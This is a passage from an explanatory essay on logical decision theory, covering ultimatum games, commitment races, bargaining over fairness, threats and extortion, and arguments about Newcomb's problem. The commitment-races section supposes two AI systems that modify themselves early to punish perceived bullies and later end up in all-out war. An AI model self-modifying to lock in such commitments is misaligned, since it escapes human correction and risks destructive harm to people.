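Yudkowsky argues that LDT is nevertheless a better starting point than CDT for understanding how people play. If rejecting $1 were just a useful kind of irrationality, he says, a Responder might as well throw a tantrum for $9 as for $5. This is a reasonable objection to treating all rejections as useful tantrums, but it is weaker against economists who explain rejections by a sense of fairness, because they can also explain why people settle on $5. Arbital concedes that laboratory subjects do not know each other's algorithms, so one could still criticise them for playing as if they did. It suggests that subjects may have evolved an instinct for how other people reason, or may know from experience what sort of people they are likely to meet.

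### When an LDT Responder accepts $1

An LDT Responder has no reason to reject $1 if her policy could not have influenced the offer. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* gives the example of a program that always offers 5% of the money, regardless of who will receive it. An updateless Responder accepts, since the program would have made the same offer whatever her policy was. Arbital gives the example of a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain, where refusing the harvest would not make the field yield more.

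Unlike a field, a simple program may have been built to exploit people who give in to simple programs. Arbital therefore recommends that a Proposer who meets a robot that accepts only $9 give in at most 55% of the time if he thinks somebody designed it that way. If he gave in to every simple program, his opponents would have a reason to turn themselves into simple programs.

A Responder may not know which kind of Proposer she faces. Suppose a fraction *r* of Proposers predict her policy and make whatever offer is best for them, while the rest offer $1 regardless. If she accepts everything, she always gets $1. If she follows Yudkowsky's curve, the predictors offer her $5, and she accepts the others' $1 about 55% of the time, so she averages:

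$5 × r + $0.55 × (1 − r)

This is more than $1 when *r* is above about 10%. If she always refused offers below $5, she would average $5 × *r*, which is more than $1 only when *r* is above 20%. So LDT can recommend turning down $1 even when most Proposers ignore her policy, but not when nearly all do.

In an anonymous experiment, the Proposer can only guess how Responders in general behave. A Responder's decision then matters to his offer only through other Responders who decide in the same way, as in the voting example. The students' acceptance rate for $1 was 20%, and it would have to reach 53% for $1 to be the Proposer's best offer. If less than a third of all Responders reason as she does, the rate would stay below 53% even if they all started accepting $1. In that case, under LDT, a selfish Responder should take the dollar and leave it to everyone else to keep offers high. One commenter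 on the forum post compares the situation to overfishing.

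## Threats, commitments and rival ideas of fairness

Each player in the ultimatum game would like a policy that the other must take as given. But if a Responder who insists on $9 meets a Proposer who insists on offering $1, both get nothing, so each player has a reason to fix a policy before the other does.

### Races to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) calls this kind of contest a commitment race. He describes agents who choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about, as both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees him do it. If both throw out their wheels at the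 same moment, they crash.

Being first depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment before making its own, not on clock time. An agent that is good at predicting others can lose the race to commit by thinking too long, because once it works out that its opponent will hold firm, it has a reason to yield. Agents therefore want to commit early, before they have worked out which commitments are wise. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and when they meet years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

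People have some protection against this, because they find it hard to bind themselves for life and because a reputation for giving in invites more threats. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems might lack both protections, though he is not certain the problem is big.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2023) examines the idea that an LDT agent has no need to rush to commit, since it can always do what it would have committed to do. DiGiovanni grants that this could prevent foolish commitments, such as one made before the agent had considered an obvious compromise. But an updateless agent also ignores information that would weaken its bargaining position, including the other side's demand. Two such agents are therefore like drivers in a game of Chicken who must choose simultaneously whether to swerve.

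Suppose each player in the $10 game chooses a minimum share without taking account of the other's. One thinks the other will settle for $1 with probability *s* and will otherwise insist on $5. Insisting on $5 gets him $5 either way. Insisting on $9 gets him $9 × *s* on average, which is more than $5 if *s* is above 5/9. If both players are that optimistic, both insist on $9 and both get nothing. Each chose the policy that looked best given his starting beliefs, so neither has a reason to yield.

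The players would avoid this if each could count on the other to reason identically and if that reasoning favoured one split. DiGiovanni doubts that even agents who follow the same decision theory can count on reasoning identically, because they may model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations.

### A rule for disagreeing about what is fair

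In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed a way for players to bargain when they disagree about fairness. In his example, two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator nothing. Over four rounds, mutual cooperation earns them 12 each and mutual defection 8 each. One program discovers that the other will cooperate in only three rounds. If the first program cooperates in all four, it will get 9 and the other will get 14.

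Both programs would do better under this deal than if both defected throughout. Yudkowsky thinks the first should refuse it anyway, because otherwise everyone who can read its code will offer it the same deal. But he doesn't want it to insist on exactly 12 each, since the other program may honestly think a different split is fair. His rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also gets less than it would get from the fair one.

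| Your payoff | Other player's payoff | Do you accept, if you think 12 each is fair? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | Yes |
| 11 | 13 | No, because the other player gains by disagreeing |
| 10 | 11 | Yes, because the other player gets less than 12 |
| 9 | 14 | No |

Suppose the other player thinks 11 for you and 13 for itself is fair. By the same rule, it can also accept the bargain that gives you 10 and itself 11, since you get less than the 11 it considers fair for you. Both players are disappointed, but both do better than the 8 they would get by defecting throughout. Neither has gained by holding out for a larger share.

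To find such a bargain, each player can list outcomes that are increasingly unfair to itself and increasingly bad for the other player. In Yudkowsky's example, the list begins with 100 each, then 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The players settle where their lists meet. The other player must actually lose, which depends on its alternatives. Suppose a shop responds to a customer's haggling by selling her only half the paperclips she wants, at an unfairly low price. This doesn't deter her from haggling if she can get the other half next door on the same terms.

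One commenter suggested accepting the split that gives you 11 and the other player 13 with 80% probability, and otherwise defecting throughout. The other player would then average 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from the fair split, and you would average 10.4. Yudkowsky's acceptance curve for the ultimatum game works the same way, but sets the probability slightly lower so that the other player averages slightly less than from the fair split.

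DiGiovanni objects that a player may refuse to join this procedure. Suppose one AI system is confident that another will back down. If the first system agrees to the procedure, the second knows that a disagreement will no longer lead to a damaging fight, so it risks less by asking for more. The first system therefore stays out. The second could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the first had stayed out, which is hard to do.

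He raises a similar objection to the simpler advice to demand a fair share and reject unfair offers more often the more unfair they are. That policy works against an opponent who adapts to it. But you chose a policy that doesn't adapt to your opponent's so that they can't exploit you, and they may have done the same.

### Armstrong's impossibility result

Yudkowsky's rule accepts some waste to remove the incentive to exaggerate. Stuart Armstrong's earlier *In the Pareto world liars prosper* proves that one can't always avoid both waste and the incentive to exaggerate. He considers procedures that choose an outcome from two players' stated preferences. He assumes that the outcome is always *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no alternative would make one player better off without making the other worse off, and that the procedure treats the players alike when their situations are symmetric. Under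 any such procedure, a player can gain by lying in at least one situation.

The proof uses two situations that look identical after a lie. In the first, players X and Y can choose one of five outcomes or a lottery over them. The utilities, with X's listed first, are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55). The situation is symmetric, so an honest procedure picks (0.95, 0.95).

Now Y claims that this outcome is worth only 0.4 to him. On the stated preferences, the Pareto-optimal results are lotteries between (0, 1) and (0.95, 0.4), or between (0.95, 0.4) and (1, 0). If the procedure gives any weight to (0, 1), Y profits, because his true expected utility is then above 0.95. To prevent this, the procedure must choose (0.95, 0.4), (1, 0) or a lottery between them.

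In the second situation, the true utilities are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.55, 0.55), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). If both players report honestly, the procedure picks (0.55, 0.55). Suppose X lies and claims that the last two outcomes are worth 0.6 and 0.95 to her. The stated preferences are then the same as in the first situation after Y's lie, so the procedure must pick the same outcome. X's true utility from that outcome is at least 0.6, which is more than the 0.55 she gets by being honest. A procedure that stops Y from gaining by lying therefore lets X gain by lying.

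A procedure can avoid this result by tossing a coin and letting the winner choose the outcome, which gives nobody a reason to lie. But this is very wasteful, since each player in the first situation would average 0.5 instead of 0.95. Armstrong later wrote in *Lying in negotiations* that the only procedures immune to lying seem to be variants of this one. The proof also assumes that the liar knows the other player's preferences. One commenter noted that economists already had a similar result, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns trade between people with private information.

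Armstrong also suggested a different rule in reply to Yudkowsky's post, under which each player gets what the *other* thinks it should get. If you think 12 each is fair and the other player thinks you should get 11 and it should get 13, you get 11 and it gets 12. This is better for both than Yudkowsky's 10 and 11. Exaggerating your fair share doesn't change your own payoff, so neither player can gain by it, but a slightly spiteful player could use it to reduce the other's payoff without losing anything. Yudkowsky's rule discourages this because the spiteful player would also lose something.

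### Garrabrant's formal version

Scott Garrabrant turned the 2013 rule into a theorem in *Cooperative Oracles* (2017). Each player has a "fair set", the set of all outcomes in which she doesn't feel exploited. The procedure picks an outcome from those in every player's fair set, such that no other outcome among them is better for everyone.

This works only if the fair sets overlap. Garrabrant ensures that they do with two requirements. Whatever the others do, each player must have some response that she would consider fair to herself, and her acceptable responses must not jump abruptly as the others change what they do. A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani then implies that at least one outcome is acceptable to everybody.

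One of Garrabrant's examples shows what happens when both players ask for too much. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, so two cooperators get 1 each. Each player thinks that she should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give her 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which she falls short of 1.1, she insists that the other get 0.1 less than 0.8. If both end up with the same payoff *u*, the most that both will accept satisfies:

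u = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − u)

This gives *u* ≈ 0.77. Each player gets about 0.23 less than if both had thought equal cooperation was fair. The theorem guarantees that the players can reach some agreement, but it doesn't determine which fair sets they should start with.

### Where the fair point comes from

The 2013 rule likewise assumes that each player already knows what is fair. Yudkowsky calls this starting point "magical" and doesn't claim to have derived it. The players can't just divide utility evenly, because utility has no natural unit. Doubling all the numbers that describe one player's preferences would change which split counts as even without changing what she wants.

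Economists have several methods for dividing gains, and these can give different answers even in a simple case. Suppose two players divide $10, and the Proposer values every dollar equally. The Responder is poorer, and each extra dollar matters less to her than the one before. Her utility is the square root of what she receives, so $4 is worth twice as much to her as $1. If they don't agree on a split, neither gets anything.

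Under the Shapley value, each player gets the average amount she adds when the players join in random order. The first to join adds nothing, because one person alone gets no money, and the second adds the full $10. Each player is equally likely to join first or second, so each gets $5. This treats a dollar as equally valuable to both players.

The Nash bargaining solution is the split that maximizes the product of the two players' gains in utility. If the Responder gets *y* dollars, the product is (10 − *y*) × √*y*, which is largest when *y* is about 3.33. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives each player the same fraction of the most utility she could get. This requires (10 − *y*)/10 to equal √(*y*/10), so *y* is about 3.82.

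| Method | Responder gets | Proposer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, in dollars | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $3.82 | $6.18 |
| Nash | $3.33 | $6.67 |

Both methods that use the players' utilities give the poorer player less than half, though many people would say that player should get the larger share. Each of the three splits is defensible, and LDT doesn't favour one over the others.

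Kokotajlo's two AI systems go to war over this kind of difference, since one uses the Nash solution and the other Kalai–Smorodinsky. If the Proposer refuses to offer more than $3.33 and the Responder refuses to take less than $3.82, they lose $10 over a 49-cent disagreement. Under Yudkowsky's approach, the Responder could accept $3.33 about 92% of the time. The Proposer would then average $6.13, slightly less than the $6.18 he could have kept by offering the $3.82 she thinks is fair.

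The methods are also easy to manipulate. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that a player who knows everyone's preferences can make either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky method select almost any outcome that both players prefer to no deal. He only has to understate how much he values the other outcomes. In the $10 game with whole-dollar offers, the Proposer could claim to prefer no deal to keeping less than $9. The only split that then appears to benefit both players is $9 for him and $1 for her. His lie has the same effect as a commitment to offer no more than $1. If both players lie like this, they usually end up with no deal.

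Arbital concedes that it may be impossible to derive a fair split from scratch. It suggests that fairness works as a Schelling point, an outcome that people converge on because they expect others to do the same. That account is plausible for an even split of $10, but it is less helpful in an unusual bargain where each side can point to a different precedent.

### Repeated demands and a ruinous third move

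Repeating a game doesn't remove the problem. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, the player who demands $7 every three rounds, and will defect forever if the other ever defects, is in effect making an ultimatum offer. An LDT player who accepts it 74% of the time keeps the demanding player's average just below the fair $6, but lowers hers to $3.74.

He could demand more than this from a patient CDT player. If he cooperates in 11 rounds out of 20 and she always cooperates, she gets $22 and he gets $49. They would get only $20 each if both always defected, so she accepts. An LDT player who thought $40 each was fair would accept at most 68% of the time. The game must have no known end, because two CDT players who knew which round was last would both defect in that round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

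Arbital describes a single-round "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma", in which either player can choose a third move, Nuke, that costs both of them $100. The other payoffs stay the same. A CDT player moves first, and the second player sees that move before replying.

If the second player also followed CDT, he would defect whatever she did, so she would defect and each would get $1. He would never choose Nuke, because by then it could only hurt him. An LDT player compares whole policies instead. If the first player can predict his replies, his best policy is to defect if she cooperates and to choose Nuke if she does anything else:

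| First player's move | LDT player's reply | First player gets | LDT player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Defect | $0 | $3 |
| Defect | Nuke | −$100 | −$100 |
| Nuke | Nuke | −$100 | −$100 |

The CDT player treats this policy as a fixed part of her environment, so she cooperates and gets nothing. The LDT player extorts $3 from her without having to carry out his threat.

But a first player who can predict the LDT player's policy can do the same to him. Suppose the first player chooses Nuke unless that policy is to cooperate whatever happens. The LDT player has three possible replies to each of three possible moves, which makes 27 policies. With 26 of them, he loses $100. If he always cooperates, the first player can defect, leaving him with $0. Under the LDT formula as its proponents have written it, he picks the policy with the best result, so he always cooperates.

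In the earlier blackmail case, the blackmailer wrote only to people who she predicted would pay, so an LDT agent could avoid blackmail by being someone who would refuse. The cleverer threatener punishes the agent for being unwilling to pay, so the same calculation leads the agent to give in.

According to Arbital, a prudent agent should refuse such threats, or at least refuse often enough that threatening doesn't pay. The necessary rate can be very low. Suppose the victim thinks $2 each is fair. If he surrenders 99% of the time and otherwise lets the threat be carried out, the threatener averages 0.99 × $3 − 0.01 × $100 = $1.97, which is less than he would get from mutual cooperation. A threatener who accepted this policy as fixed would therefore do better not to threaten.

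The formula doesn't lead the victim to this policy, though. The clever threatener chooses Nuke in response to anything short of complete surrender, so the victim would expect to lose $100 by adopting the policy. He would adopt it only if he expected the threatener to adapt to him, but the threatener is counting on him to adapt, so they are back in a race to commit.

### Attempts to make threats unprofitable

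Arbital lists a general "no-blackmail equilibrium" as an open problem. The later work described here makes progress on parts of it, but doesn't derive a refusal of blackmail from LDT.

One approach is to find a standard of fairness that doesn't reward threats. The post series *Unifying Bargaining* connects the Nash solution and the Shapley value to a third method, the CoCo value. According to *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, all three rely on contests in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other side's. A player therefore benefits from being able to hurt others.

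For example, suppose Bob's loud music is worth $6 to him and nothing to his neighbour Alice. If he plays quietly, the music is worth $4 to him, and the peace is worth $8 to her. Under the CoCo method, they start from what would happen if they didn't agree, and share any improvement equally. Without an agreement, Bob would play loudly and get $6, and Alice would get nothing. Playing quietly is worth $12 in total, so they share a gain of $6. Alice pays him $5 to play quietly, leaving him with $9 and her with $3. Now suppose Bob buys a siren that would cost Alice $20 if he used it and bring him no benefit. If they don't agree, she now loses $20 and he gets nothing. Playing quietly is a $32 improvement on that, which they again share equally, so she pays him $12. He ends up with $16, which is $7 more than he got before he bought the siren, even though he never uses it.

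The series proposes an alternative called the ROSE value, under which Alice would pay Bob just enough to match what he could get by doing whatever he likes best. He could get $6 from loud music, so she pays him $2, and the siren makes no difference. But people who have already incurred costs can do badly under this method. If a baker has baked a loaf that he would otherwise throw away, his customer needs to pay only a cent for it. If they bargain before he buys $1 of ingredients, she pays $1.01.

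The method's inventor proved that in cases like Alice and Bob's, where one player acts and the other can only pay, only this method meets a short list of conditions, including resistance to threats. The version for more general games still failed against some conditional threats. The inventor later reported a version that avoids this problem, but said much work remained. The inventor also had no argument that agents would arrive at such a method by reasoning from more basic principles.

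Other work tries to limit the damage when demands clash. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) considers agents that can read each other's code and might make incompatible demands. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how they bargain that leaves neither worse off than under their original approach, even if they still disagree. For example, they might replace a real fight with a less destructive way of deciding the same dispute. This can reduce the harm from failed bargaining without settling who should get what.

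In *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum user argued that an agent could avoid being influenced by another agent by making its own commitment before simulating that agent. The user then found a potentially fatal flaw and withdrew the general claim, leaving only a suggestion for keeping a small clash between commitments from escalating into disaster.

### Do rejected offers need a new decision theory?

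Game theorists can object that they already understand why people make threats and reject offers, because commitment is a familiar idea in their field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives an example from Shakespeare's *Henry V*, in which the king orders his French prisoners killed at Agincourt in full view of the enemy. His soldiers then know what the French will do to them if they lose, so they have a stronger reason to fight. The order changes everyone's incentives through ordinary cause and effect.

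Private information can also lead to rejections, even when both sides follow CDT. Suppose a buyer values a used car at $8,000. The seller values it at $5,000 with a probability of 60% and at $6,500 otherwise, but only she knows which. If the buyer offers slightly more than $5,000, he gains about $3,000 when she accepts, for an average of about $1,800. If he offers slightly more than $6,500, she always accepts and he gains about $1,500. He therefore makes the lower offer, and she rejects it 40% of the time, although both would have gained from a sale at $7,000.

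Bargaining can break down even when the players know each other's preferences. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) studies a game in which one player claims some resources and a second player sees the claim only imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. Conflict sometimes occurs, and noisier observation makes it more likely. If the game is repeated, the second player can deter aggressive claims when both players see the same noisy signal, but may be unable to when only she sees it.

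Proponents of LDT can reply that none of this gives a selfish Responder a reason to reject $1 in the basic ultimatum game. She sees the offer clearly, has no better alternative and has made no prior commitment. Arbital also objects that economists have one theory of rational choice and a separate account of the commitments and "useful irrationality" that rational people wish they had. It argues that if one simple rule produced both, that rule would be a better candidate for the theory of rational choice.

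The reply identifies a real difference between the theories, but LDT is not yet that simple rule. Its proponents still have to take an idea of fairness from outside the theory, and the formula leads an agent to surrender to a clever enough threatener. LDT's proponents also face the same practical difficulties as everyone else. For example, if a Responder who follows Yudkowsky's curve mistakes a $5 offer for a $4 one, she rejects it 17% of the time, even though both players agree that $5 is fair.

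## Does ending up richer show that a rule is rational?

Much of the case against CDT, and most of the case for LDT, rests on results such as one-boxers winning more in Newcomb's problem. In 1981, David Lewis reported that one-boxers had begun taunting two-boxers like him by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" (recounted in Wells, *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*). The taunt is a good objection to two-boxing only if agents' winnings show how well they chose.

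### The argument in two forms

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this probably the most popular argument for one-boxing. In its evidential form it runs roughly as follows:

1. One-boxers earn more on average than two-boxers.
2. An agent facing the boxes can foresee this.
3. It is irrational to choose an act that foreseeably earns less on average.
4. So it is irrational to take both boxes, and CDT gives bad advice.

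Causal decision theorists reject the third premise. Wells points out that the "average return" on an act is just its expected value under the EDT formula, so the premise assumes what EDT's defenders want to prove. He thinks they would do better to argue that the best explanation for one-boxers ending up richer is that they choose rationally and two-boxers do not.

Proponents of LDT can't stop there, because they think EDT is mistaken too. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that the riches of EDT agents in Newcomb's problem do not vindicate EDT, because their success does not generalize. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare whole rules across many problems:

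1. In a fair problem, an agent's payoff depends only on what it does or would do, and not on how it decides.
2. In fair problems, LDT agents earn at least as much as CDT and EDT agents, and often more.
3. The best decision theory is the one whose followers earn the most across fair problems.
4. So LDT is better than CDT and EDT.

This form of the argument is used to evaluate a rule, not a single act as in the evidential form. The evaluation also includes what happens before the agent has anything to decide, such as a driver leaving a hitchhiker in the desert.

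### Rewarding irrationality

Gibbard and Harper, and later Lewis, answered that the predictor rewards irrational people. The million was already in the box when one-boxers chose, so they would have had $1,000 more if they had taken both boxes. In Lewis's phrase, the irrational choice is "richly pre-rewarded". He looked for a case that counts against EDT in the same way and concluded that there wasn't one. EDT recommends any choice that an agent is certain comes with a large reward, so an agent who follows EDT never knowingly leaves the reward to people who reject it.

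Yudkowsky and Soares object that this reply assumes one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. Causal decision theorists often support that assumption by comparing Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion, where abstaining is plainly a mistake. But suppose someone offers a CDT agent two binding contracts. One commits her to one-boxing and takes effect before the prediction. The other commits her to not smoking and takes effect before any cancer spreads. She would sign the first, for the same reason she would hire the armed guard, and refuse the second, because it does nothing for her health. So the two cases differ even by CDT's standards. A causal decision theorist can reply that they differ only while the prediction is still to come.

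### Blue eyes and equal opportunities

Wells develops the reply with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer fills the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue leaves $1,000 behind every month and Green could not have done any better, so Blue's much greater wealth comes from his opportunities rather than his choices.

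Suppose that Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan, and most one-boxers have a certain neural property that most two-boxers lack. Wells says that the predictor gives people with this property a chance at the million, just as the observer gives one to people with blue eyes. The comparison between one-boxers and two-boxers is therefore unfair. The philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the argument from riches, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

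Neither EDT nor LDT recommends taking one box in Bluecomb, because an agent who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about it from her choice and cannot affect it. The analogy therefore works only if the neural property is like eye colour. If the scan detects how the agent will reason about the boxes, a proponent of LDT will say that her reasoning determines whether she gets the opportunity.

Ahmed's answer draws on a debate about free will. In the 1960s the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described cases in which somebody is ready to prevent a choice but never has to. In one version, Black has put a chip in Jones's brain. The chip detects a pattern that always appears before Jones decides to vote for McCain, and if it appears, Black will make him vote for Obama. Jones votes for Obama on his own. Many philosophers say he had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

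Ahmed changes the story in steps. Suppose Black can reprogram the voting machine but can't control Jones. Jones can press the McCain button but can't cast a vote for McCain, because Black will have altered the machine first. Next, suppose the machine pays out money instead of recording votes. The "O" button pays $1,000 and the "M" button pays nothing. But if the chip detects the pattern that precedes pressing "M", Black makes both buttons pay an extra $1,000,000.

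This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing "M" corresponds to one-boxing. Jones presses "O" and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones can't blame a lack of opportunity for missing the million, because he could have pressed "M" and had no opportunity to do so without getting the million.

A causal decision theorist can resist Ahmed's argument by denying that Jones was ever able to press "M", since his brain never showed the pattern, or by rejecting the usual verdict on Frankfurt's cases. The argument also works only if everyone who presses "M" gets the million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, some one-boxers find an empty box, so an agent who could have taken one box might still have got nothing by doing so. The argument is therefore a problem for the opportunity reply when prediction is perfect, but it doesn't clearly extend to the ordinary case of a fallible predictor.

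The opportunity reply also doesn't help in Oesterheld and Conitzer's box sales, because the CDT buyer could have kept his money by declining to buy.

### A case where EDT agents end up poorer

Wells also claims to have found the kind of problem Lewis was looking for, in which everyone has the same opportunities and EDT agents do worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, either for free or for $3,000. Paying looks pointless, since it doesn't change what is inside.

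But a reliable predictor has forecast whether the agent will pay for the box, and has set a light based on that forecast and the box's contents. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take the box free. It is off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expects the agent to pay. Otherwise the predictor tosses a coin to set it. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to avoid looking.

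Assume that the predictor is perfect. An EDT agent who has looked at the light values its options as follows:

| Light | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take the box free |
|---|---|---|
| On | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

For example, if the light is on and the agent pays, the predictor must have expected this, and the light would then be on only if the box held the cheque. So the agent pays whether the light is on or off, and loses an average of $2,000. It can foresee this loss before looking, so it instead spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box free, and loses an average of $1,000. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box free either way, and gains an average of $1,000.

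*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, a reply to Wells, denies that he has described a problem in which EDT agents do worse than CDT agents despite having the same opportunities. It argues that his example could stand for any of four decision problems, and that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in all of them. Even if Wells is right, his example doesn't count against LDT. An LDT agent's policy can affect the light but not the coin that determined the contents, so the agent takes the box for free and gains an average of $1,000, as a CDT agent does.

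### The alphabet test

A rule can earn a lot in one problem by luck. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine always choosing the act whose name comes first alphabetically. Since "one-box" comes before "two-box", someone following this rule would average $990,000 in Newcomb's problem, as much as an LDT agent. But in the blackmail case, they would pay every blackmailer, because "pay" comes before "refuse".

A predictor could also make the alphabetical rule profitable by giving $1,000,000 to everyone who follows it and punishing everyone else. Causal decision theorists might say that Newcomb's predictor favours one-boxers in much the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because the first predictor rewards people for how they decide, so an LDT agent who performed the same acts would still miss the reward. Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky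 and Soares call problems like Newcomb's fair, and they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't have an exact definition of a fair problem. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, but the FDT agent can never avoid it, while agents who follow other theories sometimes can. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unfair to the FDT agent. They would rather compare its results with those of a CDT agent who is punished for acting as a copy of a CDT agent does, but they know of no general method for finding the right counterpart.

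Schwarz's more basic objection is that the payoff can "depend" on the agent's behaviour in several senses. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the payoff also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. If dependence is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz sees no neutral definition on which FDT always wins.

The different senses lead to different comparisons. With a 99% accurate predictor, the results are:

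| Theory | What the comparison holds fixed | Opaque box | Transparent boxes, both full |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Everything the act does not cause | Two-boxing earns $1,000 more | Two-boxing earns $1,000 more |
| EDT | Everything the agent has observed | One-boxing earns $979,000 more | Two-boxing earns $1,000 more |
| LDT | Everything that does not depend on the agent's policy | One-boxing earns $979,000 more | A policy of one-boxing earns $979,010 more |

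Each theory does best under the comparison it favours. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents this difficulty as a debate between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The one-boxer thinks long-run riches are evidence of rationality if the agent faces the same choice repeatedly and always chooses the same way. The two-boxer replies that this compares people who had different opportunities, and the one-boxer asks her to explain which comparison would be fair.

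The fairness test builds in the LDT standard. If a problem is fair in the LDT sense, the agent's average payoff is a function of its policy alone, V(π). An LDT agent that calculates V correctly picks the policy π with the highest V(π), so no other rule can earn more on average. The second premise of the LDT argument is therefore close to true by definition, and the argument depends mainly on the third, that success in these problems is what matters. Still, the test isn't arbitrary, because it excludes the predictor who rewards alphabetical choosers, and because a CDT agent who could pick its policy before anyone had predicted it would use the same function.

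### One CDT player among ninety-nine LDT players

Wei Dai proposed a case in which LDT seems to lose. One CDT player and 99 LDT players enter a tournament in which each player plays one Prisoner's Dilemma against every other player. They can't read each other's code, so they can't treat CDT and LDT opponents differently. As in the earlier dilemma between copies, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

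The LDT players all reason alike, so they either all cooperate or all defect. If they cooperate, each gets 2 × 98 = 196 points from the other LDT players and nothing from the CDT player. If they defect, each gets 99, so they cooperate. The CDT player defects against all of them and gets 3 × 99 = 297.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, gives two replies. One is that the extra points were not due to CDT itself. An agent with a slightly different version of LDT, who did not regard its choice as linked to the others', would also defect and do just as well. This is true, but it also means that a player can profit from being unlike the majority, whatever the merits of its decision theory.

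The other reply is that the tournament is unfair. To make the comparison exact, let one newcomer join 98 LDT players. The newcomer's score then depends on both its move and its decision theory:

| Newcomer | If it cooperates | If it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Follows LDT | 196 | 98 |
| Follows CDT | 196 | 294 |

If an LDT newcomer defected, the other 98 would defect too, but a CDT newcomer can defect while they cooperate. Yudkowsky compares this to finding a $20 bill in the street. A predictor has already bombed an orphanage if and only if the LDT algorithm's output is to pick the bill up. An LDT agent leaves the money, while a CDT agent pockets it and thinks that both had the same opportunity, since the predictor has already gone.

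Yudkowsky nevertheless accepts that the orphanage example refutes a claim made by proponents of LDT, that it does well in every problem that is fair to CDT and in others too. He accepts this because a CDT agent considers the example fair and comes out $20 ahead. He also grants that the tournament, unlike the bombing, seems a fairly natural situation.

The tournament is more troubling for LDT if players can change their rule. Suppose that *n* of the 100 players follow LDT and know how many they are. When they cooperate, each earns 2(*n* − 1) points and each CDT player earns 3*n* + (99 − *n*), or 99 + 2*n*, so CDT players are 101 points ahead whatever *n* is. If players switched to whichever rule was earning more, LDT players would keep switching to CDT until only 50 remained. Cooperating would then earn those 50 only 98 points each, so they would defect. Everybody would end up with 99 points,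 compared with the 198 each would have earned if all 100 had followed LDT.

### Procreation

In Schwarz's own counterexample, a man deciding whether to have children knows that having them would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if FDT recommended not having children, he might never have existed. He would rather have a miserable life than none, so FDT recommends that he have children.

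Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a life with children 60, and never existing 0. He thinks there is a 50% chance that his father's decision followed from FDT, and that otherwise his father would have had a child regardless. For an FDT agent, the two options score as follows:

Have children: 60

Remain childless: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

He has children and gets 60. CDT and EDT agents both take his existence as given, so they stay childless and get 100.

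One commenter on Schwarz's post argues that the case is impossible. The father would need to have had children because his own existence depended on FDT's answer, and the same would have to be true of every father before him. If the first father in the line had no such reason, he would have stayed childless. Schwarz replies that the son needs only some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. That seems enough to make the case coherent, though the son should doubt the link between their choices if his father's existence didn't depend on FDT's answer in the same way.

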